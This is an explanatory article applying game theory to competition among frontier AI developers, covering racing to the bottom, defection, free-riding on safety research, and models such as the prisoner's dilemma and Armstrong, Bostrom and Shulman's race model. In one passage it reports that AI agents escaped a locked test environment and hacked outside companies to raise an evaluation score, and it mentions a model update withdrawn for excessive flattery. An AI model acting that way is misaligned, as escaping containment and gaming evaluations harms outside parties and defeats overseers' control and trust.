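# Strategic behaviour among competing AI developers: racing, defection and free-riding on safety

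## Who is competing, and the game theory needed to follow the argument

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each considers what the others are doing when it decides how fast to move and how much to spend on safety. Economists call behaviour strategic when the best choice depends on other people's choices in this way. AI developers may race, lowering their precautions to keep up with competitors. A developer may also defect, abandoning a restraint that others rely on in order to gain while they keep to it. Or it may free-ride, benefiting from safety work that others pay for while contributing little itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, helps predict when developers will behave in these ways and what would have to change for them to stop.

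This behaviour is emergent. It arises from incentives and from each party's response to the others, without anyone intending the result. At a concert, the front row stands up to see better, the second row stands because the first did, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. People inside the AI companies seem to be troubled by a similar problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no single company could ease off alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". If they meant it, many of the people doing the racing would like someone to stop it. An executive's sincere wish for safety is therefore weak evidence that the company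 will not cut back on it.

### The competitors and what they stand to win

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names the four biggest: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk runs as part of SpaceX. Meta also builds large models. The main competitors outside the United States are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers fear a slowdown at home would give China the lead, since Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are closing the gap.

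Developers compete most visibly for revenue, and the lead has changed quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rate of the two largest sellers, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's tripled over the year to August, to more than $40 billion, but still fell behind Anthropic's. By 31 October, Anthropic's was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

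A developer's revenue is connected to the capability of its models. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to its models being weaker relative to those of its rivals, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. Revenue for the quarter was still $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If a few months of weaker models can slow sales growth, a developer considering delaying a release for more testing can roughly estimate how much revenue it might lose.

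AI developers are also raising and committing very large sums. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave as a reason Anthropic's lead might not last. Most of this money goes into computing power, often years ahead. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reported that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's run-rate revenue in October. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz counts as its cash on hand before the share sale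 would cover little more than one year of this spending. A company in this position has to keep growing to meet its commitments, which remain due even if it decides to slow down.

Developers also compete for talent. They hire researchers away from one another, sometimes with pay packages worth millions of dollars, and those researchers bring their know-how with them.

The last and most speculative prize is a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can never close it. The idea rests on AI doing AI research. If a better model speeds up the building of the next one, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reported that in an amended filing in November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition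 of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Nobody knows whether such a lead would be permanent, but developers who merely believe the lead could last already have a stronger reason to hurry.

### Why safety effort can cost speed

Safety effort is the time, money, computing power or speed that a developer gives up to lower the risk of harm from its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives representative examples: putting safeguards against misuse in place and testing them, training models carefully, looking inside a model to see what it is doing, and holding it back when something looks wrong. Most of this competes with capability work for the same resources. Chips running safety tests are not training the next model, and a model under examination earns nothing from customers.

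Safety problems sometimes force a developer to stop work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

Safeguards can also burden customers. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop people's tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. A more accurate filter can intervene less often without being less safe. But customers notice interruptions and can't observe the harm an interruption may have prevented, so commercial pressure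 mostly favours fewer interventions.

Being careful does not always slow a developer down or reduce its sales. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes his company's aim as showing that one can build carefully and succeed commercially, and a reliable model is easier to sell than an erratic one. The problem lies with the precautions that do not pay for themselves.

### Payoffs, best responses and externalities

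A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, so it need not be profit. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. A public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so it could rationally give up revenue for safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would, and Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to do so in the filing.

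A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can hold even when it is bad for every player.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the person or company acting doesn't count it when deciding what to do. AI accidents are a stark example. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Insurers normally charge riskier companies higher premiums, which makes those companies bear part of the external cost and gives them a reason to be careful. If no insurer can cover a loss,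 premiums won't reflect it. The company can lose at most what it owns, and everyone else bears the rest. Chakravorti, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), complains that the filing contains little about the risks to the public, which is roughly what one would expect because the form is meant to protect investors.

### Three games

Suppose two developers each choose between a high level of safety effort (Careful) and a low one (Rush), without knowing the other's choice. Each developer ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and both have the same ranking. Three different rankings give three well-known games.

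| Game | Both careful | Rushing alone | Careful alone | Both rush | Equilibria in which nobody randomises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both rush |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both careful; both rush |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | One rushes while the other is careful (either way round) |

We can find the equilibria by fixing one developer's choice and working out the other's best response. In the **prisoner's dilemma**, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, a developer whose rival is careful gets a payoff of 3 from being careful and 4 from rushing. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 1 from being careful and 2 from rushing. Rushing is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they were careful. Mutual care is not an equilibrium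 because either developer can raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by rushing. Doing so lowers the other's payoff from 3 to 1, which is the externality.

For AI, this would mean that neither good intentions nor good information would be enough. A developer would still rush even if it knew for certain that its rival was being careful. Only changing the payoffs would help, for instance through a legal penalty for rushing or the prospect that the rival will retaliate in later rounds.

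In the **stag hunt** two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either of them can catch a hare alone. Here the best reply to Careful is Careful (4 against 3) and the best reply to Rush is Rush (2 against 1), so there are two equilibria and both developers prefer the same one. What decides between them is trust. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful then has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and rushing one of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Careful is the better choice when p is above one half. (At exactly one half there is a third equilibrium, in which each developer in effect tosses a coin, but the slightest change in beliefs upsets it.)

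The threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the payoff for being careful alone falls from 1 to −5, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but a developer must be more than 87.5% sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice. Two companies that both prefer a slow, safe path could therefore still race because neither is confident enough about the other. AI development is a stag hunt only if developers think that a lead gained by rushing is not worth the extra danger to themselves. If they do think so, inspections that let each see what the other is doing might be enough to keep both careful, without any penalties.

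**Chicken** is named after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other to see who swerves first. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that both rushing is the worst outcome for each developer, worse than being careful while the rival pulls ahead. A developer might rank the outcomes this way if it thought that both rushing would very probably cause a catastrophe that ruined them both. Each developer then does better by being careful if its rival rushes (2 rather than 1) and by rushing if its rival is careful (4 rather than 3). In one kind of equilibrium, one developer rushes and the other is careful. In another, each independently rushes half the time, so both rush together one time in four.

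In a game of chicken, a developer gets its best outcome if it can convince its rival that it will never slow down. Each developer therefore has a reason to give up the option of slowing down. Enormous advance contracts for computing power could have this effect even if nobody signed them for that reason. If both developers make themselves unable to yield, they get the outcome they both ranked last.

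In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, everyone may be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Axios cites these two features when it calls the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but they don't establish which game it is. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would rush even if it were sure that its rival would not. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not pace its development alone, which is consistent with either game.

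In reality, there are more than two developers, and each can choose among many levels of care. They compete again with every new model, and they may not all rank the outcomes the same way. It is therefore still open to dispute which of these games, if any, they are playing.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers' behaviour depends heavily on what they expect of each other, so it helps to know what they publish about their own precautions. Two kinds of document matter most.

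A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The developer defines a capability threshold in advance, checks its models against it, and commits to doing more once a model reaches it. The "dramatically accelerated progress" that Anthropic told investors it might imminently reach is one of these thresholds. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the company evidently wrote it with other developers in mind.

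A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document published with a particular model that reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can compare it with the company's framework to check whether the company did what it said it would. This check is limited because the developer writes both documents, can amend the framework, and largely decides which tests to run and how much of the results to publish. For rivals, a framework states which choice the developer intends to make, and a system card is partial evidence of the choice it made. If rivals believed these documents, that could raise p above the threshold in a stag hunt and so make care worthwhile, but in a prisoner's dilemma a rival could believe them and still rush.

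## The race to the bottom: why each developer cuts safety though none wants the result

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort in response to the others, until all of them make less effort than any would choose if they decided jointly. Several other kinds of hurry in AI look similar but have different causes and remedies, though people often use the same phrase for them.

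In a race to the bottom, competition leads developers to take less care at a given level of capability, however soon they reach it. A useful test is whether a developer would take more care if one rule bound it and all its rivals. Fast progress alone is not enough to make a race, since models may improve quickly because of a better training method, and safety work may keep up. Ordinary price competition also pushes companies to cut costs, but customers get something in return and can usually see what has been cut. Competition can even raise safety when buyers will pay for it. A single careless company would cut corners even without rivals, and replacing its managers might solve the problem, whereas new managers in a race to the bottom would face the same incentives and probably make the same cuts.

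*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how companies could keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth it, even counting the reputation, talent, data and customers that come with being first.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a simple model that later work still builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, since the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

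The parameter μ is the weight of capability in the race. A slight cut in safety can decide the race when μ is small, because the teams are nearly level, but when μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh any gain from cutting safety.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have enmity in this sense without ill will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that enmity would be low if the first mover had no great advantage, or if a disaster threatened a wider economy that the firms cared about.

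Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, because it gets s on average from its own AI and s(1 − e) from a rival's. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is an additional probability ε of disaster, but the team runs this risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

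s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%.

If both teams start at complete safety and take turns choosing their best replies, their safety levels fall towards 0.50. Each has an expected payoff of 0.50 at the start. The first team does best by cutting its safety to 0.82, which raises its own payoff to 0.54 and lowers the other's to 0.33. The second team's best reply is 0.70. The first then goes to 0.62, the second to 0.57, and so on. When both reach 0.50, each team still wins half the time, as it did at the start, but half of all victories end in disaster and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. The same holds for any number of teams. The formulas in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* imply that each firm's expected payoff is proportional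 to the expected level of safety, so all of them would gain by raising it together.

Suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. With two teams and full enmity, s = x/2. At μ = 1, the more capable of the two teams has an average capability of two thirds. The winner's safety therefore averages one third, and the risk of disaster is 67%.

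If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the runner-up does not want to overtake it. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to catch up, and that would also be its expected payoff. If the runner-up loses instead, it gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With two teams and μ = 1, the lead averages one third, which again gives a risk of 67%.

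The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at full enmity:

| Teams and weight of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

### Why more teams, enmity and information raise the risk

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when nobody has any information. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals expects to lose, so it gives little weight to what would happen if it won. Going from two teams to five lowers the equilibrium level of safety from 0.5 to 0.2.

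The less enmity a team feels towards its rivals, the less it gains by beating them, and the less reason it has to cut its own precautions. With two uninformed teams at μ = 1, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 leads both to choose complete safety, which eliminates the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

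*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds, to its authors' surprise, that the race can become more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. Teams without this information choose their precautions for an average case. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. In 2013 the three researchers thought ignorance was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now sell their models and anyone can compare them, so one of the informed cases is probably nearer the truth. This does not settle whether openness is bad for safety, because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when firms adjust their speed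 over time.

The model has two exceptions to these rules. First, public information can be safer than private information when enmity (e) and the weight of capability (μ) are both low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Second, adding teams can lower the risk when information is private, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, however, the extra teams raise the risk from 56% to 72%.

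Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out important facts, including that a developer in second place can cause a disaster too, and that real developers choose their precautions repeatedly and can react to one another. But the model does show that rational teams can produce a high risk of disaster even if they all dislike it.

### The premises and the best objections to them

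Real developers will race to the bottom only if safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". The best objection is that much safety work benefits the developer enough to justify the effort, because reliable models sell better and are more useful in the developer's own work. A developer that depends on its own models can't ignore their faults for long. Anthropic's models, for example, write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, and the company warned investors that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, as Nolan reported.

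The objection is right about much safety work, but the premise still holds. As Askell and colleagues observe, it requires only that safety work contribute less to speed than the other things a developer could buy with the same money. That is most plausible for precautions against rare catastrophes, which customers would not notice until too late. Anthropic concedes some tension between speed and safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

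The argument also assumes that being first pays much more than being second. This assumption is more open to objection, because business customers can switch between models and some already use cheaper ones. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company that buys AI called the risk of such switching "existential and, frankly, escalating", and thought some open models were as good as the expensive ones. If a lead lasts only a few months, it is worth less, and developers have less reason to cut safety to win it.

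However, easy switching can also make a short lag expensive, because customers soon leave a developer whose model falls behind. Switching also could not undo a decisive lead in AI that does AI research. The premise is therefore fairly safe for revenue over the next few quarters but speculative for anything permanent.

Developers race to the bottom only if part of the harm from a disaster falls on others. A company liable for all the harm it caused would count that harm in its decisions. Adding liability to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much would be needed. Suppose that the team responsible for a disaster gets −L rather than 0, and that teams have no information, with e = 1 and μ = 1. With two teams, L = 1 is enough to make both choose complete safety, which means the responsible team must lose as much as success would have earned it. With five teams, L has to be 4.

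So liability could work in principle, but the penalty has to be about as large as the prize or several times larger, which may be more than the company and its insurers could pay.

Developers may cut safety even though their executives would suffer from a global catastrophe like everyone else, because sharing in a loss doesn't make them count all of it. In the model above, every team gets the worst payoff after any disaster, and all of them still cut safety. In Tan's (2025) model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared cost cancels out when each competitor compares moving with waiting, so the choice depends on fear of coming second. This is most convincing for a developer that thinks its rivals will cause the same danger whatever it does. If its own restraint would noticeably lower the risk, some of the cost still counts in favour of waiting.

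Finally, developers may be unable to prevent these cuts by contract. All of them would be better off with more safety, but an agreement to provide it would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily observe safety effort. A foreign developer may also refuse to sign. American competition law is a further complication, though it might not forbid such agreements. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites official guidance under which the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of joint standard-setting case by case. The paper also distinguishes standards for safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

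A developer might instead bind itself. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Even a fully binding arrangement would constrain only one company. The premise that competitors cannot bind each other is the one governments could most directly make false, because a law can bind them all.

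### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given, whereas Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

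In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of what it has into getting ahead. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This matters for competition policy, which normally treats more rivals as good for the public.

The expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative for the firms once their number passes a critical level, yet they still race. Dziuda explains, in a summary by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive can therefore sincerely believe that the race is a bad bet and still want the company to take part.

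Whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms they can still lower the risk, because each firm can invest more in safety as well as speed, but with many firms they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that it may be better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or to add a cautious public project. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly may also lead its rivals to slow down. All of these results assume an enormous reward for being first, so the doubts about that premise apply here too.

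### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the pressure to race into parts and estimates the size of each. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each put a constant share of their computing power into capability research, 5% into safety, and the rest into serving customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. If they avoid a catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

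Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure to danger. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard of disaster added up over the whole period. The hurdle is Gan's term for the smallest reduction that would make a developer accept one more month of delay.

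For a single developer, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% through discounting, its preference for money now over money later. Better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%. The developer weighs this total of 2.75% against the additional hazard, but it counts only the threat to its own stake, a third of what the industry stands to lose. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard falls by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

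If one rule bound all three developers, the hurdle would be only the 0.25 points for discounting. The rule's makers would count the danger to every developer's stake, and one of the developers would win the prize whatever speed the rule set. The table below shows the results of Gan's calibration, and the takeoff time in the third row follows from Gan's formula.

| Case | Hurdle (percentage points of cumulative hazard) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
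|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but the contest's share depends on the order of removal. If we first make each developer count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, because ignoring two thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

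The starting figure of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. With a starting figure of 25%, the contest's average share is 44%, so the externality explains slightly more than half. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half of their computing power to research. The 7.5 points are therefore the amount needed to explain such a fast race, and no one has measured them in a real company. The more solid result is that discounting and the externality alone are much too weak to explain a race this fast in the baseline.

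The common rule in the table would nearly halt capability research. If the developers could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, their best common rule would allow 7.7% for research and leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. Even this rule serves only the developers' joint interests, since the model leaves out losses to the public. Counting those losses would presumably make the rule stricter.

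Gan also finds that pressure increases with the number of developers. The hurdle is 5.0 points with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. If each newcomer also adds its own hazard, developers may respond by doing less research, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one developer to five.

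Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. If all three developers must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they shift computing power from customers to research, raising research's share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race. The accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, sets up safety audits but does not limit speed.

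Restraint by one developer also has a limited effect. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what binding all three would achieve. The rivals in Gan's model slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, but if the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

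In Gan's model, openness could in theory work as well as a common rule. If all developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would move everyone forward. They would then slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, public information lets teams see a rival's lead but not share in it. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and either practice restores some of the competition. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out.

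## Free-riding on the safety work of others

A developer free-rides when it benefits from safety work that others pay for and does less of its own than it would if nobody else did any. Using a published method doesn't alone make a company a free-rider, since researchers publish methods for others to use.

Developers can free-ride without racing. A company that sells cheap models a year behind the frontier may not be trying to come first, but it can still save money by copying its rivals' safety techniques instead of developing its own. It would save this money even if there were no prize for coming first, and so no reason to race. Free-riding also differs from defection, because a free-rider may have promised nothing. A developer does both if it pledges money to a joint research fund and then withholds it, because it breaks the agreement and free-rides on the members that paid.

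### Why nobody pays for shared research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A published technique for detecting deception in a language model meets both conditions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that markets may supply too little safety because the company doing the work bears the cost while the benefits spread to everyone.

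Suppose that one unit of shared safety research costs its funder 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of four developers, including the funder. The group gains 0.6 after the cost, but a developer that pays for the unit alone loses 0.6, so nobody pays. If all four funded one unit each, every developer would pay 1 and receive 1.6, a net gain of 0.6. Any one of them could then gain 1.2 by not paying while the others still did, which makes this a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

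The result changes if one developer has much more at stake. If the unit is worth 1.2 to the market leader, the leader will pay for it alone and the others will benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might supply some AI safety in this way. But even such a member stops paying when the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that member. If the benefits grow with the square root of total spending and four developers value them equally, the four would spend 16 times as much acting together as they would if each considered only its own benefit.

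### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The amount of a public good can depend on the sum of the contributions, on the smallest one (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished these cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Varian illustrates them in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with a city under attack. If the builders work on a single wall, its strength may depend on their combined effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the height there matters. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

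The benefit from published alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, depends partly on everyone's combined effort and partly on the best single effort. Small findings accumulate, but only one team would need to find a decisive solution. AI Impacts (2016) therefore classes technical alignment as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids.

Free-riding is a serious problem both when safety depends on the sum of developers' efforts and when it depends on the single best effort, or "best shot". In Varian's model of the sum, the developer with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work. Adding identical developers does not change the total effort, although the amount worth having grows. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be even worse with a best shot. AI Impacts is more hopeful, since one government might want a solution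 enough to pay for it alone. These views are compatible, because a single sponsor may make a substantial attempt and still spend far less than the result is worth to everyone.

The order in which developers choose can make the shortfall in safety work worse. If the developer with the most to gain from that work can commit first to doing none, it may leave the work to a rival with less at stake, and the rival will do less than the first developer would have done.

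Safeguards against misuse are closer to a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least protected model that is capable enough. Securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, works similarly because a thief needs only one copy to run the model. Both points apply only among models of comparable capability. Poor security at a company far behind the frontier gives away little, whereas an open-weight model that matches the leaders makes their own protections much less useful.

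When safety depends on the least careful developer (the weakest link), a developer gains nothing by leaving the work to others, because cutting its own effort lowers the protection it receives. With two developers, each one's best response is to match the other's effort, up to the level it would choose if the other's effort were not a limit. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards resembles this response. If the two developers are identical, any equal level of effort up to that maximum is a Nash equilibrium, and both prefer the highest, so the problem is mainly one of trust, as in a stag hunt.

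In experiments with people, Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that free-riding was least common with a weakest link and most common with a best shot. This offers only limited reassurance, because developers differ in how much they care about safety, and the one that cares least sets the level for all. They also don't know how much protection is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that this kind of uncertainty is especially damaging with a weakest link, where nobody can make up for one person's low contribution.

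The two kinds of public good may also need different laws. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, Varian shows that a fine on whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply gives that party the right incentive. When safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, making one party compensate the other for every failure does not generally work, since both have to take care. A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard, can keep both careful. This suggests minimum standards for safeguards and the security of model weights, and shared funding for research.

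### Who benefits from which safety work

Developers have the strongest private incentive to adopt safeguards that protect their own customers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it withdrew an update worldwide because it had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that public-interest institutions focus their support for alignment on work that reduces accidents or misuse, since alignment also has commercial value.

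These incentives are weaker when the harm falls on outsiders or when the harmful feature sells. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or other high-stakes problems of models already in use. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, and they have much less access to data on how people use the models.

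A developer can also rely on its customers' safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator imposes a weak safety standard on the specialist alone, the general developer can invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without regulation.

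A developer can prevent rivals from free-riding on its safety methods by keeping them secret. This protects its lead, but rivals must then rediscover the methods or do without them, even though the developer would lose only its lead by sharing them. Some safety methods also improve capabilities, which gives a developer another reason for secrecy. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep findings internal.

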